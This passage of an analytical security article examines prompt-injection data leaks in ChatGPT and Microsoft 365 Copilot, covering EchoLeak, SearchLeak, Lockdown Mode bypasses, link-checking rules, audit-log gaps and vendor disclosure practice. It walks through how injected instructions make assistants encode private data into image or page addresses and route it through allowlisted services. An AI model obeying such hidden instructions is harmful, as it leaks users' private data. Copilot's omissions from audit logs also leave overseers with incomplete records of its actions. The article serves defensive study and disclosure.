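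OpenAI could also limit the number of requests. When url_safe first appeared in 2023, Embrace The Red recommended allowing only one image, or a handful, in each response. This is reasonable for images but difficult for a feature such as Deep Research. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues found that the research agents they studied visited 70 to 140 domains per user request. A limit of ten would make such an agent almost useless, while a limit of 140 would allow more than enough requests to leak Maria's name. A limit on visits to any one site might work better, though an attacker could spread the pages over several domains.

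Another approach is to hide which links the agent needs. Liang and colleagues built a defence that downloads everything a page links to, whatever the user has asked, and lets the agent choose among the local copies. If ChatGPT opened all 36 letter pages every time, the attacker could not tell from the requests which letters it needed. When the agent needs pages that aren't stored locally, the defence mixes the requests for them with others picked independently.

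The researchers tested it on 500 StackExchange questions, using four agents and three models. They scored how well an attacker could recover a question's subjects on a scale from 0 to 1, accounting for both missed subjects and wrong guesses. The average score was 0.89 without a defence, and none of four existing defences lowered it by more than 0.03. The new defence lowered it to 0.39 but raised the number of pages fetched per question from 6.5 to 27.9.

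The study did not test OpenAI's rule. Its attacker built new pages during the attack, and the rule would probably have blocked any addresses that the crawler had never seen. But an attacker could get a set of generic addresses into the index and change the pages behind them later, because the published rule compares addresses, not content.

No limit can remove the leak entirely while ChatGPT can still contact outside websites. In *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, Metere (2026) points out that an agent can always reveal one bit by choosing whether to send a message. Metere proposes a system that gives each destination a budget of bits and delays or cancels suspicious messages when the budget runs out. A similar budget for links would let OpenAI state how much could leak to one site in a day. Customers could then decide whether that was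 acceptable for the data they had connected.

### Rehberger's response

Rehberger called the paper "a great read" and wrote that he liked the transparency. He considered the rule a significant improvement that made attacks more complex but did not solve the problem. He had earlier guessed that OpenAI used Bing's index, but learned from the paper that it uses its own.

Publishing the rule seems to have given attackers little help with the one-address-per-letter trick, which researchers had already demonstrated in public. Attackers did learn that their pages must be in the index, but they might have worked that out by trying old and new pages.

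Rehberger was more worried about whether OpenAI would apply the rule everywhere. Developers who build a new product may not know that the check exists, a problem he had often seen in his security work. The iPhone and macOS apps had lacked the original url_safe check for months.

PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs* had already described a newer example, a leak in the website where developers review conversations from applications they have built with OpenAI's models. PromptArmor built a test application for checking bank customers. A poisoned source made the model write an image address containing a customer's private data. The application detected the suspicious reply and did not display it. But when a developer opened the conversation log to investigate, OpenAI's log viewer loaded the image and sent the data to the attacker. Several of OpenAI's preview tools for developers also loaded images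 insecurely.

PromptArmor reported the flaw through Bugcrowd on November 17, 2025, and answered questions about it several times. The report was closed as not applicable on December 4. OpenAI later told PromptArmor that it had not seen the report because Bugcrowd had handled the triage. After PromptArmor published its findings, OpenAI confirmed the flaw and reopened the report on January 22, six days before it announced the link rule. Even a perfect link rule for ChatGPT would not have protected these developers, because the log viewer loaded the images without an effective check.

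### Safe Url in Atlas, Deep Research and apps

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection*, published on March 11, 2026, calls the mechanism Safe Url. It says the mechanism applies when Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, opens pages or uses bookmarks, and when Deep Research, the feature that ShadowLeak had exploited, searches or visits pages.

OpenAI says most attacks it knows of fail because the model refuses to follow them. Safe Url is for attacks that do persuade the model. It either shows the user the information that would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. A company expects some customers to deceive its staff, so it limits the refunds one employee can approve.

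OpenAI's March post says Safe Url is designed to detect when information from the conversation would be sent to a third party. The January rule instead checks whether an address is already public, which is only an indirect test for private information. It can flag a harmless new page, and it can miss a name spelled out through a series of requests to public addresses. The two descriptions are compatible if OpenAI has added other checks, but neither post mentions any that would detect a pattern across several requests.

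Asking for confirmation also has limits. Maria would probably recognise her own name in a web address, but in ShadowLeak the model encoded the data first, so she would have seen a meaningless string of characters. A plain warning that the address may contain private data would still help her, as long as she didn't see such warnings every day.

OpenAI says it takes "a similar approach" with two other features, Canvas and ChatGPT apps. They run small programs in a sandbox that can detect unexpected communications and prompt the user for consent. In the post, OpenAI does not explain what counts as unexpected.

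OpenAI's technical documentation describes at least one exception for apps. In *Verifying URLs used in apps*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer complains that users see a warning whenever they click a link in the developer's app, although apps from companies such as Uber and Booking.com don't seem to trigger it. A reply points to a setting called "redirect_domains". According to OpenAI's *Reference* for app developers, developers use this setting to declare trusted destinations for external links.

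This setting is a list of trusted domains, the type of rule that OpenAI considered inadequate in January. The risk is lower here because the user clicks the link, whereas the January rule mainly concerns pages that ChatGPT opens by itself. But users rarely read the entire address before clicking, and an address on a trusted domain can still contain private data.

### What outsiders can check

Before OpenAI published its rule, researchers often couldn't tell whether a result showed a fault. When nine of Rehberger's 36 image addresses passed the check in 2023, he didn't know whether OpenAI had intended to allow them. Now a researcher can create an address that has never appeared on a public page, place it in a harmless test document and see whether ChatGPT opens it without a warning. If it does, either the check has failed or OpenAI allows an exception that the January post doesn't describe.

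The rule may already have one exception. As Rehberger understands it, ChatGPT treats an address as safe for the rest of the session if the user types it into a message. The test address must therefore come from the document, not from the researcher's own message.

An exception can undo an otherwise sound rule, as happened with Anthropic's page-fetching tool for Claude. That tool also accepted only exact addresses, which had to come from the user or from Claude's search tool. But Willison (2026) explains that it could follow links inside the pages it had fetched, which allowed the leak through alphabetical links.

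Outsiders can learn much less about OpenAI's index. They don't know how many addresses it contains, how quickly the crawler adds new ones or whether it ever removes them. A website's owner can check the server's log for visits from OpenAI's crawler, but a visit doesn't prove that the address is now on the approved list. Tenable found in November 2025 that both Bing and OpenAI's crawler contributed to ChatGPT's search results, but it could not determine what each contributed.

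The rule would also fail if addresses from users' private conversations could enter the index. A researcher could test this by mentioning a unique address in a conversation, without asking ChatGPT to open it, and watching the server's log for several months. A visit from the crawler would be a strong reason to doubt the claim that the index is independent of conversations, unless the address had leaked in some other way. The absence of a visit would be only weak evidence for the claim.

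OpenAI has not published a complete list of the products and features that use Safe Url, which makes its coverage hard to check. A researcher can test Atlas and Deep Research separately, but a result for one is weak evidence about the other or about later products.

It can be hard to tell whether Safe Url stopped an attack. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested whether hidden instructions could make models leak confidential values. ChatGPT resisted in all 48 valid trials, although the underlying attack succeeded up to 100% of the time when the researchers used the model through OpenAI's programming interface. They could not see inside the product and did not attribute the difference to a particular mechanism. By the earlier formula, 48 failures give a 95% upper bound of about 6% on the attack's success rate. That bound applies to the product as a whole on the day of the test, and training, a filter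 or the link rule could each have stopped the attack.

A researcher who wants to test the link rule separately should use a request that the model has no reason to refuse. For example, a test page could ask ChatGPT to add the word "blue" to an unpublished address and open the resulting link. If the warning about an unverified link appears, the researcher knows that the check was active for that request.

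## Microsoft Copilot: a public record for some flaws and silence about another

Unlike OpenAI, Microsoft has committed to issuing CVE identifiers for critical flaws on its own servers. The Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC) handles reports about the company's assistant, Copilot, so researchers can deal with the vendor directly instead of through a bounty platform. In 2025 and 2026, Microsoft published CVE entries for several Copilot leaks, but none for a flaw that had left gaps in customers' records.

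### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs, and can search the emails and files that its user is allowed to open. Researchers at Aim Security spent about three months working out how it operates. In January 2025 they told MSRC that a single email could make Copilot leak private data without the recipient clicking on anything. They named the attack EchoLeak.

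Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, calls EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Hidden instructions in an email make Copilot put private data into a web address. Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, describe how the attack got past several Microsoft safeguards. It evaded a classifier meant to recognise injected instructions. It also used a less common notation for the link, which got it past a filter that removes links from replies. The link was the address of an image, so the browser requested it automatically. Copilot's content security policy should have blocked the attacker's server, but it allowed a Microsoft Teams service that fetches material from other sites, and the data went out through that service.

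Goldman's (2025) *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* reports that Microsoft first tried to fix the flaw in April, but further security problems around it came to light in May. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Allows Corporate Data Theft* dates the final patch to May. Aim waited until June 11 to publish. Its co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman that five months was "on the (very) high side". He said this was partly because the flaw was so new that Microsoft needed time to find the right teams and explain the problem to them.

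Microsoft thanked Aim and said it had dealt with the flaw before any customers were affected, a claim outsiders cannot check. Microsoft also said it was adding "defense-in-depth measures" but did not describe them.

### What Microsoft published about EchoLeak

Microsoft reserved the identifier CVE-2025-32711 on April 9, the month of its first attempted fix, and published the entry on June 11. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the record in a public database, gives Microsoft's full one-sentence description of the flaw: an AI command injection in Copilot "allows an unauthorized attacker to disclose information over a network".

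The entry does not mention that the attack arrived by email or that the data left through Teams, and it omits the April fix and the problems that followed. Microsoft's only link in the record is tagged "patch", but it leads to an advisory in which Microsoft explains why there is nothing to install. In the advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft writes that it has "fully mitigated" the flaw and published the entry "to provide further transparency".

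The entry does give a severity score, on a scale from 0 to 10. Microsoft scored EchoLeak at 9.3, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both rated the ease of the attack at 3.9. Microsoft rated the impact at 4.7, because it judged that the attack could reach beyond the vulnerable component and could alter some data. The database disagreed on both points and rated the impact at 3.6. Its score is the sum of the two numbers, 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5. For a flaw that reaches beyond its own component, the formula multiplies the sum by 1.08, which gives Microsoft's result:

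(3.9 + 4.7) × 1.08 ≈ 9.3.

These numbers help a customer judge how dangerous EchoLeak was before the fix. They give no indication of how well the fix works.

Since June 2025, the CVE programme has updated the record with a link to Aim's article, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA has added an assessment that lists no known exploitation. As of November 2026, Microsoft had not changed its original one-sentence description.

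Microsoft has faced complaints about terse entries for years. In 2022, critics called its update notes cryptic, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Microsoft*. The company's answer appears in the headline: "We Don't Want to Zero-Day Our Customers". A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before customers have a patch. The concern applies much less to a hosted service such as Copilot, because Microsoft can fix a flaw for everyone before it publishes anything, though a description of the fix could still help someone find a bypass.

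### Copilot's missing audit records

Companies that use Microsoft 365 can keep an audit log of who opened which file and when. Copilot opens files on behalf of its users, so the log has to cover those files too. Microsoft defines one field of each Copilot record in its documentation as references to "all resources" that Copilot accessed in response to a request.

On July 4, 2025, Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio noticed by chance that the log sometimes left files out, while he was testing a feature that depended on it. He then found that he could cause the omission deliberately by asking Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it. Copilot produced the summary, but the log did not record that it had read the file.

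Korman reported this to MSRC the same day. His account, Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, describes a confusing process. On July 7 the report's status changed to "reproducing". When he went to provide more evidence on July 10, Copilot already behaved differently, although the status was still "reproducing". He worried that Microsoft would quietly fix the flaw and then say it could not reproduce it. When he asked, MSRC changed the status to "develop" without explanation, and Korman concluded that "The statuses aren’t real".

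On August 2, Microsoft told him that it would release the full fix on August 17 and that he could publish the day after. The change he saw in July was therefore probably a partial fix. However, heise online's *Microsoft's Copilot falsified access logs for months* describes it as a fix that Microsoft had apparently rolled out silently.

Korman later learned that Michael Bargury of Zenity had found the same problem a year earlier and presented it at the Black Hat conference in August 2024. People in that audience had therefore known how to read files unnoticed for twelve months before the fix.

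### Why the flaw got no identifier

Korman asked when Microsoft would assign a CVE identifier. MSRC replied that it assigns them "when customers need to take action to stay protected", and that Copilot would receive this fix automatically. Microsoft had followed that practice in 2022 but abandoned it for critical flaws in 2024, and Korman sent MSRC a link to the newer policy. MSRC then explained that it had rated the flaw "important", one step below "critical". Korman had not heard of any rating before then.

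The second explanation fits the policy, as Korman acknowledges. It also fits Microsoft's treatment of other Copilot flaws. In the same month, August 2025, Microsoft issued an identifier for a leak in Copilot's business chat, which it rated critical, according to STAR Labs' *Microsoft 365 Copilot's Business Chat* (2025). In March 2026 it issued one for a flaw rated only "important", listed in GCVE's *MSRC_CVE-2026-26133* (2026), but customers had to update the affected phone apps.

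Korman objects to the policy itself. The CVE programme's rules recommend an identifier for any flaw that "requires action or risk assessment by parties other than the CNA or Supplier", where a CNA is an organisation that assigns identifiers. A company with an incomplete log has no fix to install, but it must still assess the risk of relying on that log in an investigation or a lawsuit. Korman argues that Microsoft should consider this for each flaw instead of excluding every hosted flaw below "critical".

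Microsoft has a practical reason to limit which flaws it publishes. When it announced the 2024 policy, it acknowledged that some customers don't want to spend time on flaws that require nothing of them. But it also added a column to its security guide so that customers could filter out such entries. One more entry for the audit-log flaw would have taken those customers very little time.

An identifier might not have been the best way to tell customers anyway, since a one-sentence entry like EchoLeak's would hardly have explained which records were missing. Tenable's head of security made a similar point in 2022, after Microsoft silently fixed a flaw in its Azure cloud. He told TechTarget that he was much more concerned about transparency and disclosure than about a way to classify cloud flaws. Microsoft could have refused the identifier and still notified the administrators of every affected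 company. Instead, it told Korman on August 14 that it had no plans to disclose the flaw.

Korman published his findings instead, and the AI Incident Database, a public list of AI failures, added the case as *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Allegedly Allowed File Access Without Audit Log Entry*.

### Why the fix does not repair old logs

Fixing a leak such as EchoLeak makes customers safer from then on, and so does the audit-log fix. But customers use the log to check past activity, and the fix cannot add records that Copilot never made.

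Suppose Maria Lopez's employer learns in September 2025 that a competitor obtained a confidential salary list in June. An investigator searches the log for everyone who opened the list that month and finds only Maria. If a colleague had asked Copilot to summarise the list without linking to it, the log would omit the colleague's name, leaving Maria as the only suspect. Unless the investigator knew about the flaw, they would have no reason to doubt the log and look for other records.

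Korman also mentions companies subject to HIPAA, the US health data privacy law, which may rely on these logs to meet its technical requirements. These companies could have told an auditor in good faith that their records were complete.

Nobody has published how often Copilot accidentally left a file out of the log, but even a low rate would affect many companies. If each file had an independent 1% chance of being left out, a company whose staff had Copilot open 500 files would have about a 0.7% chance (0.99^500) of having a complete log. On average, five records would be missing, and the company could not tell which ones.

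Customers may have been able to fill some of the gaps from other sources. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) says that Microsoft also keeps records of Copilot conversations in users' mailboxes and offers a separate interface for retrieving them. The article doesn't establish whether the older mailbox records include the missing file names, and it notes that Microsoft seemed to have changed what those records contain. Microsoft could have answered that question for all customers in one notice that also gave the date the problem began.

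The same article's author independently retested the flaw by asking Copilot to find and summarise a document without linking to it, and this time the audit record listed the files. Korman had triggered the flaw simply by asking, so this result is fair evidence that Microsoft had changed something. It is very weak evidence that the accidental omissions had stopped, because a log that misses only some records will often pass a single test.

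### Copilot Studio: two records disappear again

A second logging flaw affected Copilot Studio, a Microsoft tool that companies use to build their own agents. In late August 2025, the monitoring company Datadog found that Microsoft's log was missing four kinds of changes to these agents that Microsoft's documentation listed as recorded. Knowles (2026), in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, explains that an employee with permission to edit an agent could have removed its login requirement, turned off the recording of its conversations, published the new version, and then questioned it anonymously from outside the company. The security team would have found no record of the changes or the conversations.

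| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2, 2025 | Datadog reports the missing records |
| September 15 | MSRC confirms that it can reproduce the problem |
| October 2 | MSRC asks Datadog to test again |
| October 15 | Datadog confirms that the log now records all four kinds of change |
| November 13 | Datadog reports that two of the four are missing again |
| December 16 | MSRC expects another fix by January 15 |
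| January 16, 2026 | The log records one of the two some of the time |
| March 2 | MSRC says its engineers cannot reproduce the problem |

MSRC handled this report better than Korman's. It told Datadog the severity rating, again "important", within three weeks, and invited a retest. Datadog had also reported a fifth missing record, but Microsoft replied that the log was working as intended and corrected its documentation.

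If Datadog had stopped after the successful retest in October, its customers would have believed that the log was complete. Knowles calls the later failure a regression, a fault that returns after a fix. Microsoft may have changed something in the weeks between the two tests, or the fix may have been unreliable from the start. For example, if the log recorded each of the two changes only half the time, both would be recorded in a quarter of cases when each was tested once. Knowles doesn't say how many tests were run in October, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

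More tests would have helped with the second possibility. To show with 95% confidence that the log misses fewer than one change in twenty, a researcher needs 59 correct records in a row for each kind of change, since 0.95^59 ≈ 0.05. Datadog could have made all these changes on one day, then waited the same 24 hours it did for late records to appear. But tests in October could not have revealed a fault that Microsoft introduced in November, so someone has to repeat them at intervals, as Datadog did.

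It is unclear why Microsoft could not reproduce the fault. Its engineers may have tested under different conditions, or the fault may depend on something specific to Datadog's account. When Datadog published on March 10, the log still did not record the two changes consistently.

Publication let customers respond to the gap in the logs. Knowles lists searches of other Microsoft logs that identify who signed in to Copilot Studio during the affected weeks. The results don't show what anyone changed, but they give an investigator a short list of people to ask. Copilot's users would have benefited from similar advice about the missing file names.

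### SearchLeak

In June 2026 the security company Varonis published *SearchLeak*, which describes another way to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot, this time with one click. The method combines three weaknesses in Copilot's search page.

First, a link to the page could contain a question, which Copilot treated as an instruction as soon as the user clicked the link. Tenable had found a similar weakness in ChatGPT a year earlier. In the question, the attacker instructed Copilot to search the user's emails and write an image address containing part of one.

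Second, Microsoft's safeguard acted too late. Copilot converted each finished reply into plain text so that the browser would not load any images. But the browser displayed the reply as Copilot wrote it, and requested the image before the conversion.

The third weakness was in the content security policy, the same kind of list Microsoft had used to fix Bing Chat in 2023. This one allowed images from Bing, and Bing has a feature that looks up an image from its web address, which Bing's own server fetches. The browser sent its request to Bing, as the policy allowed, and Bing then passed the stolen text to the attacker's server in a request of its own, which the browser could not control.

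EchoLeak had used Teams in much the same way. After that attack, Microsoft either didn't check every service on the list for the ability to fetch outside addresses, or it checked and missed Bing's image search. Microsoft did not say in the EchoLeak entry whether it had reviewed the whole list or only closed the route through Teams, so researchers couldn't tell from the entry whether the other services were worth examining.

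Varonis had also seen the first weakness before, when it used ready-made questions in Reprompt, an attack on the consumer version, Copilot Personal. It was surprised that they still worked in the business version. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* dates the report of Reprompt to August 2025 and its fix to January 2026. Microsoft took longer to fix CoSnitch, another attack on Copilot Personal through a crafted link. Sri Lanka CERT's *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability* records that Varonis reported it in December 2025 and Microsoft fixed it on August 18, 2026.

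SearchLeak needed all three weaknesses, so Microsoft could have stopped it by fixing any one of them. The choice of fix greatly affects what an attacker can still do. If Microsoft only stopped links from submitting questions, an attacker might send the same instructions by email and still use the other two weaknesses. If it only removed Bing's ability to fetch images, an attacker might use another service on the list instead.

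Thanks to Varonis, outsiders can check some of this. They can put a harmless question in a link and see whether Copilot answers it automatically. They can also read the current content security policy in a browser to see whether it still lists Bing, although Microsoft might have left Bing there and changed its image search instead.

### Have Microsoft's entries become more informative?

Microsoft published its entry for SearchLeak, CVE-2026-42824, on June 4, eleven days before Varonis described the attack. The entry, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), is worded much like the EchoLeak entry from a year earlier.

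| | EchoLeak, June 2025 | SearchLeak, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rating | Critical | Critical |
| Microsoft's score | 9.3 | 6.5 |
| Description | One sentence about AI command injection | One sentence about command injection |
| State of the fix | "fully mitigated" | "fully mitigated" |
| Action for customers | None | None |
| What Microsoft changed | Not stated | Not stated |

The description covers at most the first of SearchLeak's three weaknesses. The score is lower partly because the victim had to click a link. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) points out that this score seems inconsistent with the "critical" rating, and that the National Vulnerability Database again gave a different score, 7.5. The rating is Microsoft's own judgement and does not follow from the score, yet it decides whether the public gets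 an entry for a flaw in a hosted service.

Microsoft also gives SearchLeak an adjusted score of 5.7, lowered because an official fix exists and there is no proven attack code. The formula applies the same reduction for any official fix, regardless of its quality.

Some entries are so general that readers cannot tell them apart. GCVE's *CVE-2026-42827* (2026) lists a May 2026 Copilot flaw with exactly the same title and description as SearchLeak. Microsoft's August entry for CoSnitch repeats the standard paragraph about a fully mitigated flaw. Customers now get more entries than before 2024, but the entries reveal no more about the fixes than EchoLeak's did.

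This matters most for flaws that Microsoft finds itself. Aim and Varonis published long articles that make up for the short official entries, but when Microsoft finds a flaw, the entry may be all that the public sees. In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported that it had found a greater share of that month's flaws itself than in earlier months, many of them with the help of AI.

The March entry for the phone apps was more useful. GCVE's *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) gives the version of the Android app that contains the fix, 16.0.19815.10000, so customers can check whether they have it and researchers can compare it with the previous version. A hosted service has no version number that customers can look up, but Microsoft could name the part it changed. For SearchLeak, a sentence such as "Copilot no longer submits questions contained in links" would have given customers something to test. Once Varonis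 had published the attack, attackers would have learned little from that sentence that they could not find out by clicking a link of their own.

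## Two ChatGPT flaws of autumn 2026, published in detail after their fixes

In its entries for EchoLeak and SearchLeak, Microsoft did not name the part of Copilot it had changed. The public learned much more about two fixes to ChatGPT in the autumn of 2026. Check Point, a large security company, and Parameter, a smaller one, had each found a way to steal conversations through HTML previews, a feature that displays working web pages inside a chat. Both flaws were in ordinary web code, and outsiders can check much of what OpenAI changed.

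### What Lockdown Mode promises

Check Point's attack got past Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people who handle sensitive information. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) says the company introduced it for enterprise customers and began extending it to personal accounts on June 4, 2026. The setting turns off or limits features that connect ChatGPT to the outside world, including Deep Research, live connectors, images in replies and file downloads. ChatGPT can still read web pages, but only stored copies.

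On its help page, OpenAI describes the aim of Lockdown Mode as preventing "the final stage of data exfiltration" by limiting outgoing requests (quoted in Willison, 2026, *OpenAI Help*). The company does not claim that the mode stops prompt injections. If Maria Lopez uploads a file containing a hidden instruction, ChatGPT may still follow it and give her a misleading summary, but it should be much harder for ChatGPT to send a line from her medical letter to the attacker.

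Such a promise is fairly easy to test. A researcher can show that Lockdown Mode has a gap by finding one request in a server's log that the setting should have blocked, whereas showing that a model rarely obeys hidden instructions takes many trials.

Willison liked the setting but noted its awkward implication that ChatGPT's default settings do not provide robust protection against a determined attacker. OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote that the setting is "not meant for everyone" and suits people whose work or data puts them at higher risk.

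Those people could read a list of the features that Lockdown Mode restricts. Brinsa (2026), in *ChatGPT Locked the Doors and Left a Window Open*, points out that HTML previews were not on it. OpenAI had added previews to ChatGPT in February 2026, the same month it announced Lockdown Mode. The weakness of a list of features to turn off is that a new feature stays on until someone thinks to add it. But OpenAI may have left previews off the list deliberately, because previews had their own protections.

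### How a popup escaped the preview

When ChatGPT writes a web page as code, the user can preview the page in the chat. The code might come from a stranger, so ChatGPT ran it in a sandbox made of two nested frames. A frame is a section of a web page that displays another page, and the browser can restrict what the code inside it does. Code in the preview could not read ChatGPT's cookies or stored data. If it tried to load something from another server or open a new window, ChatGPT asked the user for approval.

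In Check Point's report, *ChatGPT Lockdown Mode Bypass*, Alexey Bukhteyev describes a gap he found in the approval step. *Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode With a Popup* (Duggan, 2026) summarises how it worked. ChatGPT had replaced the browser's normal function for opening windows with a version that asked the user first. But a page can create a frame inside itself, and each new frame has its own copy of the normal function. Code that used this copy could open a popup without asking the user.

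The browser opened the popup because the frames' permissions allowed it. Those permissions also let popups run without the sandbox's restrictions, so the new window was outside both the preview and Lockdown Mode, and its contents could communicate with the attacker's server. OpenAI's rule about publicly indexed addresses apparently did not help, since it covers pages that ChatGPT itself opens.

The attack was most dangerous in a desktop app that Check Point calls ChatGPT Classic, where the popup opened without a click. The researchers built a custom GPT that sent the whole conversation to their server while the user simply talked to it. In a browser, the victim first had to click somewhere in the preview, because browsers normally block popups that open without a click. The attacker could also fill the window with a fake ChatGPT update or login page, and in the desktop app the window carried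 ChatGPT's icon.

Check Point's report does not describe any real attacks, according to Duggan. It is also unknown how many people had Lockdown Mode turned on.

### Why removing two permissions was a good fix

On September 18, OpenAI told Check Point that it had removed the outer frame's permissions to open popups and to let them escape the sandbox. Check Point repeated the attack and found that it no longer worked. The company published its findings on November 5, 48 days after the fix. Duggan found no CVE identifier for the flaw.

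OpenAI's explanation is more informative than the retest, because Check Point's attack would have failed in the same way if the company had kept the permissions and replaced the window function in every new frame as well. With that fix, an attacker could have looked for another untouched copy of the function. Because OpenAI removed the permissions, the browser itself blocks the window from opening. It also applies the outer frame's restrictions to every frame inside it, so adding more frames doesn't help the attacker.

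Anyone can check whether the permissions are still missing, because they are part of the page that ChatGPT sends to the browser. A researcher can open a harmless preview, find the outer frame with the browser's developer tools and read what it allows. The researcher can then have the preview try to open a blank window from a nested frame. This second test is worth repeating in the desktop app, since OpenAI's url_safe check reached the iPhone and macOS apps months after the website.

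A later update could undo the fix. Links that open in a new tab usually need the popup permission, so a developer might restore it if users complain that links in their previews don't work. The check takes only a few minutes, so a company that relies on Lockdown Mode could repeat it regularly.

The fix closed one way out of the preview, but 25 days later, on October 13, Parameter found another that did not need a popup. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that Check Point considers the two flaws different vulnerabilities in the same component.

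### How a shared chat could take over an account

ChatGPT users can publish a conversation and send others the link. Goyal (2026), in *Do the Math*, describes how Parameter used such a link to run its own code in the account of anyone who opened it while signed in.

Suppose Maria opens a stranger's shared chat, which contains an interactive graph and an HTML preview. The browser treats the preview as a different website from the ChatGPT page around it, so code in the preview cannot read Maria's conversations directly. Parameter did not find a way to break this separation.

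However, browsers let a frame send messages to the page around it. Goyal compares this to a mail slot, which lets someone post a letter but not come in. The arrangement is safe if the page checks who sent each message before acting on it.

ChatGPT's graph used MathLive, a third-party maths component with its own on-screen keyboard. Loading the graph also loaded MathLive code into the main page. This code waited for messages about the keyboard but did not check who sent them. One type of message could change the keyboard's layout, and the layout could contain any HTML. The preview could therefore send a layout containing HTML from the attacker's web page, and MathLive would insert it into the main ChatGPT page.

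The inserted HTML could not run a program immediately, but it could create a new frame. This frame had no sandbox, and the browser treated it as part of chatgpt.com.

The last obstacle was ChatGPT's content security policy, which blocked scripts written directly into the page but allowed those from a few other sites, including YouTube. The researchers found a YouTube service that returned a script containing commands they had put in the request. OpenAI's url_safe check and Microsoft's policies for Copilot had failed in a similar way, because they allowed a large company's domain without excluding the services on it that strangers could exploit.

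The attacker's code could then do almost anything in Maria's account that the ChatGPT website could. In Parameter's demonstration, the code listed the victim's recent conversations, opened a private one and sent part of it to an outside server. The data left through a request for an image, as in the 2023 leak (Willison, 2026, *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*). Parameter used separate accounts for the test and did not attack real users.

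The model had written the preview earlier, in the attacker's own chat, and asking it for a web page is normal, so Parameter did not have to deceive Maria's assistant. KIberblick's *ChatGPT* (2026) describes the model's output as only the means of transport. Training the model to resist hidden instructions would therefore not have fixed the flaw.

The researchers needed several attempts to turn their discovery into a realistic attack. In the first version, the victim had to connect or use an app that the researchers controlled. They then put the preview in an attached file, but the graph disappeared when they shared the conversation, so MathLive did not load. Finally, they put the graph and the preview directly into one chat. In the most reliable version, the victim had to click "Preview" once. In a later version, the preview opened by itself.

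### Ten days from report to publication

KIberblick gives the dates of Parameter's report, which went through OpenAI's bug bounty programme:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| October 13 | Parameter finds that a message to MathLive can insert HTML into the ChatGPT page |
| October 18 | Parameter reports the flaw |
| October 21 | OpenAI reproduces the attack and raises its severity from P2 to P1, the highest level |
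| October 22–23 | OpenAI fixes one version of the website and changes the content security policy |
| October 26 | OpenAI finishes fixing the second version, closes the report and pays $5,000 |
| October 28 | Parameter publishes |

OpenAI fixed the flaw in eight days, compared with 81 days for ZombieAgent. The fix was probably faster partly because OpenAI's engineers could follow the attack step by step to the missing check, and adding a check is much simpler than deciding which links an assistant may open. Parameter had also shown the harm clearly. According to The Hacker News' *A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session* (2026), OpenAI reproduced both the running of outside code and the theft of a private chat.

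Not every flaw in web code is handled this way. The leak that PromptArmor found in OpenAI's log viewer also had an ordinary cause, but OpenAI reopened that report only after PromptArmor published its findings.

Willison thought $5,000 was "a bit cheap for a vulnerability this serious". It seems low for an attack that could take over an account through a link, when OpenAI was offering up to $100,000 for exceptional findings. In OpenAI's favour, the attack worked only on people who were signed in and opened the link, but people often open shared chats, and OpenAI itself chose the highest severity rating. Parameter may since have received more, because OpenAI's November increase also covered recent bounties.

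### What Parameter learned about the fix

OpenAI uses two versions of the ChatGPT website's frontend, the part that runs in the user's browser. The Hacker News reports, based on Parameter's account, that both versions rejected the attack's messages by October 26. Readers therefore learn which step of the attack was blocked, which is much more useful than learning only that the attack had stopped working.

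Neither The Hacker News nor KIberblick describes how Parameter confirmed this. The simplest way would have been to resend the messages from a preview and see whether the keyboard changed. Parameter could also have read the new code in the browser, since it had found the flaw in the live website's code.

By October 23, OpenAI had changed the content security policy, which blocked part of the attack, but only one frontend had the main fix. The other frontend's main page still accepted messages from the preview, although the complete attack might have failed there too. A researcher who repeated only the complete attack, without testing each step, could have concluded that OpenAI had fixed both frontends. An attacker who found another permitted site with a service like YouTube's might then have been able to exploit the remaining flaw.

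The Hacker News similarly explains that blocking YouTube would not have stopped the preview from putting HTML into the main page. According to Parameter, the real causes were the missing sender check, the HTML in the message and the unsandboxed frame.

Rejecting the preview's messages blocks this attack. It would still be useful to know whether OpenAI changed how MathLive handles HTML. If not, an attacker who took control of a sender ChatGPT trusts could still insert a malicious layout. OpenAI could prevent this by stripping dangerous HTML from every layout.

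A researcher would also have had to test both frontends. Someone with the repaired version on October 23 would have seen the messages fail while other users remained exposed. Tenable had faced the same difficulty in 2025, when OpenAI first released a fix to 1% of users.

### Why these fixes are easier to check

Code that runs in the browser is sent to the user's computer, so anyone can read it. It is usually compressed and hard to follow, but a researcher can compare the old and new versions, as with a patch for a word processor. Unlike such a patch, OpenAI's fix reached users when they loaded the page, so they had no update to postpone.

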